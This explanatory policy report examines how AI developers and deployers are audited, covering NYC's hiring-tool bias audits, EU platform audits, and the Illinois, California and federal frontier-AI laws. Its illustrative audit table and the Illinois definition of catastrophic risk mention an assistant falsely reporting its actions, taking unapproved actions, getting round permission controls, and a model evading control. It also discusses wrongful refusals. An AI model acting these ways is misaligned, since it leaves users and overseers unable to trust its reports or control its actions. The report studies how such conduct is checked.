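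The proposal's four categories cover most of what Just Capital's respondents ranked highest, but other worries are harder to fit into them. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 64.4% at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would "make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not". No auditor could trace that effect to one developer. Respondents were also more likely to rate AI as very or extremely risky for society (48.6%) than for themselves (24.1%). People often assume that bad things happen to others, which may explain part of the difference. Widespread worry about broad social change, including job losses, would also produce such a difference.

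The need for a direct link between a company and a harm may be less of an obstacle than it appears. No one can trace a particular flood to one company's emissions, but auditors still check carbon footprints because there are agreed ways to measure a company's contribution. An auditor could similarly check a developer's figures on how many customers use its products to replace staff. The lack of an agreed unit for skills, comparable to a tonne of carbon dioxide, looks like the more serious problem.

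### Breaking down one claim

Suppose a developer sells an assistant that answers questions, shops, and manages email and files. It advertises that the assistant "acts in its users' interests". An auditor cannot check the slogan, but can check narrower requirements that most users would recognise as part of it. The figures below are illustrative.

| Criterion | Evidence | Threshold | What it leaves out |
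|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant does not favour sellers that pay the developer | Contracts with sellers, and 2,000 shopping requests run with and without the list of paying sellers | Paying sellers come first at most 2 percentage points more often when the assistant has the list | Favouritism learned in training, which would affect both runs |
| The assistant tells users truthfully what it has done | A random sample of tasks, comparing its messages with the system's logs | False reports in fewer than 1% of tasks, with 95% confidence | Tasks it reports honestly but does badly |
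| The assistant asks before it spends money, deletes files or sends messages | The code that controls permissions, a month of logs, and attempts to get round the controls | No unapproved action | Users who click "yes" without reading |
| The developer does not reward keeping people in conversation | Training objectives, product experiments and staff bonus targets | No reward for time spent with the assistant | Dependence that develops anyway |
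| The developer deletes conversations when users ask | Deletion requests from 50 test accounts, followed by a search of storage and backups | All conversations gone within 30 days | What a model has already learned from them |

A threshold also determines how many tasks the auditor has to check. If an assistant makes a false report in 1% of tasks, an auditor who samples 100 tasks still has a 37% chance of finding none (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). The auditor would have to sample 299 tasks to bring that chance below 5%. Even an assistant that passes this test could make thousands of false reports a day if it carries out a million tasks daily. The auditor can calculate how many tasks to sample, but someone still has to decide whether 1% is acceptable.

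A threshold for the average rate can fail to protect the interests of small groups. Suppose nine-tenths of the tasks are in English and the assistant makes false reports in 0.2% of them. It could make false reports in 5% of tasks in other languages and still pass, because its overall rate would be 0.68%. The developer could prevent this by applying the threshold to each language separately, but the auditor would then need at least 299 tasks in every language. The extra testing costs more, which is one reason an auditor paid a fixed fee might prefer not to check small groups separately.

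The bonus targets belong in the audit because a company that pays its product team for longer conversations will probably get them. An auditor can find this incentive in pay records before anyone has measured dependence in users.

An assistant could meet all five criteria and still give terrible advice. The IAASB allows a practitioner to report on one part of a subject if suitable criteria exist for that part, but the report may need to state that it does not cover the whole subject. The practitioner should also consider whether the company has left out a more important part that had a worse result. For this assistant, the auditor should report a finding on each of the five criteria and refuse to let the developer advertise the findings as proof that the assistant acts in its users' interests.

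### When interests conflict

Criteria that protect only users can reward an assistant for harming other people. Suppose a man asks the assistant to work out from holiday photographs where his former partner lives. The assistant finds the address, reports truthfully what it did, and later deletes the conversation at his request. It has met every criterion in the table, but it may have put the former partner in danger.

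Criteria applied in a fixed order are easier to audit than a total score that weighs all the interests together. Under a fixed order, the assistant must first respect certain limits on harming others and only then serve the user. The misuse category suggests some limits, such as no help with fraud. A total score would require a common measure for very different things, such as a minute saved for ten million users and a woman's safety. It would also let a developer offset severe harm to a few people with small conveniences for many. With fixed limits, however, the assistant may refuse reasonable requests, such as a tenant's request for help with a tough but lawful letter to a landlord. The auditor should therefore measure wrongful refusals as well, and report results for users and for other people separately so that good results for one group cannot hide bad results for the other.

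Conflicts between users and society are harder to detect. If an assistant helps one person apply for 200 jobs in an afternoon, that person gains an advantage. If everyone does it, employers are overwhelmed and applicants may be no better off than before. No single conversation looks harmful, and every developer could truthfully say that its users asked for the help. Brundage and colleagues leave out structural effects of this kind. An auditor could at most check whether a developer looks for them and tells anyone what it finds.

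### Who gets to choose

One objection is that choosing criteria is political, even when the result looks technical, and the history of the NIST framework supports this. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House tasked NIST with removing references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, and a revision is in progress. An auditor who uses the framework as a checklist could find that a topic has disappeared from the next edition, even though the company and its products haven't changed.

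The companies may also end up writing the criteria. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports on an October 2026 plan under which the US Director of National Intelligence may let industry leaders set up their own organisation for safety and security standards. These leaders understand the technology better than almost anyone, and their standards could be useful. But their companies would be judged against standards they wrote themselves, and the public would have no part in choosing those standards unless the plan gives outsiders a real say.

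In other cases the public cannot see the criteria. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* reports that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not release it. The IAASB expects criteria to be available to a report's intended users, who otherwise cannot understand the result. A developer that knows the test questions can train its model to answer them, which justifies keeping the questions secret, but it is much harder to see why the requirements and thresholds should be secret too.

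Defenders of auditing can accept that the choice of criteria is political and still think audits are worth having. A speed limit is a political decision, but whether a car exceeded it is a matter of fact, even if the driver disagrees with the limit. If nobody outside the company sets criteria, the result isn't neutral either, because the developer's own priorities become the standard.

Some criteria are also less divisive than others. Republicans, Democrats and independents hardly differ in how many see AI as at least somewhat risky for society (84% to 87% in Eom and colleagues' survey), and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found the broadest support for accuracy and safety. It makes sense to begin with these criteria, though people who agree that safety matters may still disagree about what counts as harm. Stopping there would be a mistake, because the people a biased system treats worst are often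 a minority, and a majority may not rank their problem highly. Human rights can help correct for this because they apply regardless of public support.

The speed-limit comparison holds only if different people set the limit and measure the speed. An auditor who chooses the criteria, interprets them and judges the result has a great deal of unaccountable power, however good their intentions. Legislators or a standards body with an open process could make the main choices instead, leaving the auditor to fill in technical details. Where the auditor still has to choose, the audit report should list who selected each criterion and which affected groups had no say, so that readers who disagree with the choice can discount the conclusion.

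## Auditing companies that deploy AI: hiring tools and online platforms

Lawmakers have already chosen audit criteria for two kinds of deployer. New York City has required independent audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and these centre on one statistic. The European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, which cover a long list of duties, some precise and others very vague.

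### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use certain software to screen candidates for a job or promotion, for instance by ranking résumés. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and summarises it in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. An employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice.

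New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor to compare how a hiring tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and combinations of these. The employer must then post a summary on its website. Each violation can cost up to $1,500 per day, according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper. But the law sets no minimum score, so an employer can comply with it and still use a tool that does very badly in the audit. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

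The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under DCWP's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) points out that two employers could use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. Suppose both buy a program that scores applicants from 0 to 100, and one interviews whoever scores highest. If the other tells its recruiters to give the score and the cover letter equal weight, it doesn't need an audit, even if the recruiters rarely read the letters.

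### Working out the impact ratio

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains how auditors calculate the impact ratio, which is a group's rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool decides who advances, the rate is the group's selection rate, meaning the share of its applicants who advance. If the tool only gives scores, the rate is the share of the group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

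Suppose a hiring tool selects 80 of 200 men and 28 of 100 women. The selection rates are 40% and 28%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70. Under the "four-fifths rule", US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. This is only a rule of thumb, and a ratio above or below 0.80 does not settle whether an employer broke the law.

A low ratio can also arise by chance. A common check divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error, using the overall selection rate of 108 out of 300, or 36%:

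z = (0.40 − 0.28) / √(0.36 × 0.64 × (1/200 + 1/100)) ≈ 2.04

Statisticians conventionally call a difference significant if z is above 1.96, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 5% of the time. This result only just qualifies. If the tool had selected one more woman, z would have fallen to 1.87. The impact ratio takes no account of sample size, so it can alarm people about a small employer and reassure them about a large one:

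| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 (40%) | 7 of 25 (28%) | 0.70 | 0.8 |
| 80 of 200 (40%) | 28 of 100 (28%) | 0.70 | 2.0 |
| 4,000 of 10,000 (40%) | 3,400 of 10,000 (34%) | 0.85 | 8.8 |

The employer in the last row meets the four-fifths rule, but its gap is almost certainly not due to chance. If the tool had selected women at the same rate as men, 600 more women would have advanced.

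### What the ratio leaves out

A tool that picked applicants at random would be useless, but its impact ratio would be close to 1 in a large sample. The ratio compares groups and doesn't measure whether the tool finds people who can do the job. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), considers that the central question for any screening device under civil rights law. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026), she warns that automated tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't adequately explain. An auditor who only counts selections by group would not notice if the tool rejected qualified men and women equally often.

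For tools that give scores, an impact ratio based on the median can hide a disparity among the top scorers. If 500 men and 500 women apply for a job and 250 of each score above the median, the published impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 50 highest scorers, and they are 40 men and 10 women, the ratio at the interview cut-off is 0.25.

Missing information can matter even more, because many applicants don't state their sex or race. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked this information for some applicants, and in several audits the applicants left out for this reason outnumbered those included. To see how much this could change the results, the researchers assumed that everyone with missing data belonged to one group and that the tool had selected either none or all of them. Suppose another 50 applicants in the earlier example did not state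 their sex. If all were women, the selection rate for women could range from 28 out of 150 (19%) to 78 out of 150 (52%). With the rate for men still at 40%, the impact ratio could range from 0.47 to 1.30.

Using this method, the researchers found that 70% of the impact ratios they could check might really be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. That still leaves a lot of uncertainty about a result that an employer may present as evidence that its hiring tool is fair.

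The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants. If there is too little real data, auditors can use test data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and a job seeker would learn nothing about the tool from those results. Such cases were fairly rare, since only 16% of the audit reports used test data and 75% used historical data.

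Small groups can drop out of the results. The city's final rule, DCWP (2023), allows auditors to exclude a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The exclusion avoids publishing ratios based on a handful of people, but Wright and colleagues found that it removed 20% of the ratios in the reports they collected, most of them for Indigenous groups. Pooling several years of data could keep such groups in. The law does not require auditors to examine age or disability.

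### Who complied, and who checked

Soon after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues tested whether a determined job seeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for information from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The employers came mostly from a list of companies that had hired Cornell University graduates, so the results may not apply to jobs in warehouses or restaurants. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers had audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Only 11 employers had published both.

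The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a report might use no such tool, or might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition. It might also have paid for an audit and hidden the result. An outsider cannot tell an employer that is breaking the law from one to which the law does not apply, a problem the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One company used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply with the law.

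Suspiciously few of the published impact ratios, 9 of 386, were below 0.8. In a companion study, people working in the audit industry said that many, if not most, tools on the market violated the four-fifths rule, though the tools with published results may have been fair. Several audit firms had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a good reason to withhold a bad ratio. It is not an offence under Local Law 144, but a rejected applicant could use it as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which might cost far more than the city's maximum fine, which the researchers put at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

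Gerchick and colleagues later assembled a larger collection of 116 audits, published in 44 reports up to November 2024, and 53% of these audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less than it seems to with the earlier study's 2.3%, which is a share of ratios rather than audits. The 13 distinct reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each. If every ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of such reports would contain at least one (1 − 0.977^30 ≈ 0.50). The comparison is rough because the ratios are not independent, but it shows how an employer can truthfully say that nearly all its ratios pass even though about half of the audits in the larger collection contain a failure, as a critic could truthfully point out.

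Auditors also calculated the ratios differently. The law compares each group with the most successful one, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of audits contained one that did, evidently because the auditors had chosen other comparison groups. Some employers also posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old one. Of the 25 reports from 2023, the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13.

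The city did little to correct any of this. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review that called DCWP's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. It also reports that DCWP found one problem when it reviewed the audits published by 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

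The 32 companies came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. All of them had therefore published something. This meant the review could not detect missing audits, only bad ones, and it left out the companies most likely to have ignored the law. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their figures match DLA Piper's.

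DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. The first claim is weak, because null compliance makes such evidence very hard to find and the city had hardly looked. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to keep better records of complaints, consult the city's technology office and ask companies to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also declined to fully investigate the 17 potential problems the Comptroller had found, so nobody knows how many were real violations.

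DCWP has since gained a commissioner more inclined toward enforcement, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports that DCWP has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a focus on algorithmic decisions. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. DCWP is better equipped to look for violations than in 2025, but more staff will not help much if employers can still decide for themselves that the law doesn't cover them.

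Burrows writes that the Trump administration is attacking the legal protection against disparate impact, meaning practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. Without that protection, employers would have less reason to worry about a low impact ratio, so they might become more willing to publish bad results but less willing to fix the tools. State law could keep some of the pressure on employers. Illinois rules in force since January 2026 require employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and prohibit them from using it to discriminate (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). New York City's law has no such prohibition.

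### The yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids one of New York's main problems, that companies can quietly decide the law does not apply to them. The European Commission designates "very large" online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and publishes the list. Article 37 requires each one to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, and because the list is public, a missing audit is easy to notice.

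The auditor checks whether the platform has met all its duties under the relevant chapter of the act and followed any codes of conduct it has joined. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer questions. The act requires auditors to have technical skills and expertise in risk management, and it forbids fees that depend on the result. Hiring software is usually harder to audit, because the employer that hires the auditor has only leased the tool and can't see its inner workings or training data.

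For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and then gives an overall opinion in the same three forms. Under the Commission's detailed rules, a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that failed one of 80 duties would get the same overall opinion as a platform that failed all 80. The rule stops a platform from making up for a serious failure with dozens of easy successes, but readers have to go through the individual conclusions to see which duties the platform failed.

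If the opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend improvements. The platform then has a month to adopt a report on what it will do, and it must justify any recommendation it rejects. Within three months of receiving the audit, it must publish both reports, although it may remove confidential material. New York requires considerably less, since an employer there can publish a very poor ratio without having to act on it.

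Platforms published the first round of reports in late 2024. Some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. This is understandable, since the regulator could reach a different view a few months later, but it leaves readers without an auditor's conclusion on duties where someone already suspects a problem.

The main criticism is that some of the audit criteria are vague. A platform must assess the "systemic risks" that its service creates, such as harm to children's wellbeing, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. Other duties are easy to check. For example, a platform must offer at least one version of its recommendations that does not rely on profiling the user. An auditor can switch this option on and test whether the recommendations still change with the user's history.

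Suppose a video platform changes its recommendations so that teenagers see 15% fewer videos promoting extreme diets. One auditor might call the change effective because exposure fell, while another might call it inadequate because a typical teenage user still sees several such videos a week. Bogen's objection that the act lacks concrete expectations is strongest in cases like this.

Defenders of the act can reply that no single number would suit an encyclopaedia, a clothes shop and a video app, and that a number set in law would soon be out of date. They can add that the Commission does not have to accept the auditor's view and can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. These are good reasons to keep the law general, but weaker reasons to have no shared measures at all. The Commission could publish a method for each type of service and revise it yearly, so that platforms of the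 same type would at least report comparable figures.

The choice of method matters as much as the criteria. An auditor of the video platform could read the minutes of the meeting that approved the change, inspect the code, or create test accounts for imaginary 14-year-olds and count the diet videos they receive. The minutes would prove that the company made a decision, but the test accounts would come closer to showing what teenagers see. They would still be imperfect, because a real 14-year-old's friends, moods and viewing history are hard to imitate. A conclusion of "effective" should rest on at least some evidence about what reaches users.

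### Examining how a tool came about

The New York audits would not reveal that a company bought a tool it did not need, or that the tool's users had warned against it. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a process to uncover such problems. They reserve "audit" for checks on a system's outcomes, usually after release, and use "assurance" for examining both the outcomes and the work that produced them. Their process is also an audit under ISO's broader definition.

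The assessor first identifies the people in six roles: the leaders who wanted the system, its designers, its developers, those who deployed it, its users, and the people it affects. The assessor interviews them about every stage of the system's life, from the reason for building it to monitoring its performance. A chart of responsibilities shows which questions matter most for each role. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documents.

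Next, the assessor gives the system separate grades for process and outcome on each of a long list of topics. The grades are "lagging", "basic", "intermediate" and "industry-leading". One topic is whether a tool fits an organisation's existing work. A team that never considered how staff currently do the task gets "lagging" for process. The outcome is also "lagging" if the old way of working is better than the AI on every relevant count.

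Finally, the assessor gives the whole system one of four ratings and recommends improvements. The lowest rating means the assessor had too little access to evaluate the system. The other three mean the system falls short of baseline expectations, meets them without evidence of best practice, or meets best practice. Giving poor access its own rating is sensible because an organisation then gains nothing by withholding its records.

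The researchers tried the process on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents, which a large private firm had built and already abandoned. They interviewed four of the firm's employees. Leaders had pushed for the tool to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was technically feasible. The team had not properly consulted the intended users and, in its designer's words, ended up "building something that no one was asking for". Testing the finished model's accuracy would not have revealed this, but a few conversations at the start might have saved the cost of building it.

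The other system was a tool that a public agency was testing to help it allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed seven people. One user wanted to know how the model would affect people in need of housing but had no way to get concrete information. Three successive teams had worked on the tool, and this turnover made its history hard to reconstruct. An auditor who arrived after release would have had even more trouble finding out why the first team made its choices.

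Kim and colleagues also presented the process to six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. Most found it comprehensive and easy to learn. Some worried that different assessors would reach different judgements, and one thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI, the kind that frontier developers make. Another could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to an outside assessment voluntarily.

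The trial's results are encouraging for the interviews but provide very little evidence about the rest of the process. The researchers collected no data, performance records or documentation from either system, so they never tested the half of their method that deals with outcomes. They did not interview anyone who needed housing. They had also used the first system to develop their grading scheme, so it is unsurprising that the scheme fitted. They had no comparison group, so an experienced consultant might have found the same problems without the method. The researchers describe their evidence as exploratory and call for longer studies to track whether organisations improve.

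### Lessons for audits of developers

New York's experience suggests that a company should not be able to exempt itself from an audit law without telling anyone. If a law required an audit for each "major new model" and a developer called its next model an update, outsiders, like the Cornell students, could not tell whether the developer had broken the law. A regulator could prevent this by requiring developers to file a short signed explanation whenever they decide that a model is exempt. Doing this for all of New York's employers would be a large undertaking, but there are so few frontier developers that a regulator could read every explanation.

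The rules also need to cover damaging findings. If a developer must publish such a finding, gets no legal protection for doing so and faces only a small fine for hiding it, its lawyers may advise hiding it. One solution is a "safe harbour", which would stop people from using a published finding against the company in court, but this could deprive the people harmed of their best evidence. It might be better for the auditor to send the full result straight to the regulator, so the developer can't withhold it.

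Someone should then redo part of the work. DCWP read 32 companies' audits and found almost nothing wrong, and its verdict would have stood if the Comptroller had not checked them again. For audits of developers, a regulator could pick a few each year and have different experts repeat the main tests. This would not take many staff, but auditors would have to keep their data and developers would have to keep the audited version of the model. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require a public central archive, a standard machine-readable format and a version number for each tool. A version number is even more useful for a frontier model, because the developer may change the model several times between audits.

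Audits of developers could also provide information that audits of deployers lack. An employer can count whom a hiring tool selects, but only the vendor can explain what data the tool was trained on or what changed in the latest version. If an auditor checked those things at the vendor, every employer that leases the tool could use the findings. Each employer would still need its own audit, because it sets the cut-off score, and a tool that treats men and women equally at the median may not do so among the top 50 applicants.

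Written criteria can also lead auditors to check only what is required. Nearly all the New York audits covered only the groups that the law lists, although auditors were free to examine age as well. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) reports a similar worry from interviews with 15 assurance professionals and experts. Some welcomed technical standards because they bring consistency, while others found that in practice standards often limit what an assessor examines. A law on developers could reserve part of every audit, perhaps a fifth of the hours, for questions that the auditor chooses and does not announce beforehand. The results would be harder to compare across companies, but developers would find it harder to prepare only for the listed questions.

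## Laws and bills that would require audits of AI developers

New York City and the EU already require audits of some deployers. Illinois has the first US law requiring audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028. California has passed rules for auditors but doesn't require any developer to hire one. The EU relies on outside testing of models. Members of Congress have introduced several bills, but none has become law.

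### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, on 6 July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 110 to 0 in the state House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. The audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model using more than 10^26 calculations, including any later fine-tuning, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. Such a developer must hire a third party for an independent audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies.

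The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which requires the developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, and risks from the company's internal use of its models. The developer must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use. Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

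The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded control. The definition would not cover a chatbot that made a million teenagers emotionally dependent on it.

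The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions help protect secrets, but an auditor who cannot keep copies will struggle to show later what their conclusion was based on.

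The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls, set out the methods and the information reviewed, and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

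Developers decide what to redact from the audit report, but they may remove only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify the redactions where they can do so safely. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to hold some, but a developer could probably refuse to provide one.

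A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, so people harmed by a model cannot use it to claim damages.

The same penalties apply to a developer that breaks its own framework. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" because they expose gaps between policy and practice. Audits are partly meant to expose those gaps, but the exposure gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. It is much harder to show that a developer broke a promise to "consider appropriate testing" than a promise to run a specific test before every release.

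### Whether the Illinois audit tests safety

The Illinois audit mainly tests compliance. Suppose the imaginary developer from earlier writes in its framework that it will add safeguards if a model helps amateurs complete more than half of a set of practice cyberattacks. Its newest model helps them complete 45%, and the developer releases it without adding safeguards. An auditor can confirm the 45% and report that the developer followed its framework. The Act gives the auditor no basis for objecting that 45% is already too dangerous, because it requires developers to have thresholds but doesn't set any.

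The framework must also describe how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house. An auditor could confirm that the review took place and that the right people signed it without judging whether the safeguards were adequate.

The audit covers compliance only with Section 10 of the Act, because the text refers to "this Section". Cooley and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describe it more broadly, as an audit of compliance with the Act. The duty to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours is in Section 15, and protection for whistleblowers is in Section 20. An auditor would therefore check whether the company followed its own procedures for handling incidents, but would not have to check whether it reported them to the state on time.

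Two parts of Section 10 could bring auditors closer to testing safety: the assessment of internal controls, which includes whether the senior staff responsible have real authority, and the ban on false statements. If a developer announces that its model cannot help an amateur attacker, an auditor who takes the ban seriously would want to see the evidence and might rerun the test. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so a developer could rely on a weak test, be wrong and still comply.

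The Act is better designed than New York City's hiring law in one respect. From January 2027, large frontier developers must file a yearly disclosure statement, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. A company can still wrongly decide that it falls below the thresholds, but its absence would be easy to notice because the list will be short.

### States that require no audits

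California and New York have similar laws, but neither requires audits, according to Cooley. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and both use the $500 million revenue threshold. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million in both states, and New York can impose up to $3 million for later ones.

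In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a law under which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. Without an audit duty, much of that verification depends on what the companies choose to disclose. Singer and colleagues argue that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

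On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 requires the agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 (summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state AI law.

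The phrase "California's new audit requirements" in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) is easy to misread. SB 813 expressly does not require any developer or deployer to undergo an audit, so California will have rules for auditors before anyone is required to hire one. An analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the two laws are groundwork for later audit requirements and predicted that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

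CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the bill would have given developers a legal reward for certification. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

Another version would have had a state commission write two sets of standards. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, one would have covered minimum legal compliance and the other systems that substantially exceed it. The final law has no such standards for AI systems. Organisations that apply for designation propose their own benchmarks and methods, so two of them could follow their approved plans and still reach different conclusions about the same model.

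Virginia is still studying the licensing of independent verification organisations. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that HB 797 directs a legislative commission to investigate and recommend a licensing system for them. DLA Piper describes a similar study under SB 384. Legislators could have a licensing bill to consider in early 2027.

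### Self-assessment and outside testing in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" before a high-risk AI system goes on the market, to show that it meets the act's requirements, such as those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. For most of the uses that the act lists as high-risk, including hiring, the provider does the assessment itself, so it is closer to a first-party audit than to the independent audits that Cooley groups it with. An outside body takes part mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices.

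The AI Act's rules for the listed high-risk uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Vietnam's law is stricter as written. According to Cooley, it requires high-risk systems to undergo conformity assessments, audits and independent testing before deployment and again after significant changes.

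Conformity assessment does not apply to general-purpose models as such. Since 2 August 2025, developers of new models with "systemic risk" have had to evaluate them and reduce the risks. Developers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

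Developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter commit to testing their models themselves and having qualified, independent external evaluators test them too. They can skip the external tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they looked for qualified evaluators early enough but could not appoint any.

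The Illinois audit and external evaluation under the code cover different parts of the problem. An outside evaluator might find that a model is good at hacking but never learn that the company's engineers use an unfiltered version. An Illinois auditor should discover that use, because the framework must cover internal use, but might accept a poor hacking test because the company promised nothing better in its framework.

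### The bills in Congress

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). An earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have required large developers to hire licensed verifiers to audit them twice a year, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act instead divides developers into two groups and requires a different kind of examination for each.

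The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a large frontier developer as one that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. Starting a year after the bill became law, these developers would have to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with their own safety frameworks. This is close to the Illinois audit, but the revenue and spending thresholds would cover some different companies. For example, a start-up that had trained a frontier model and, over three years, had $100 million in revenue and spent $2 billion on developing AI would need a federal audit but not an Illinois one.

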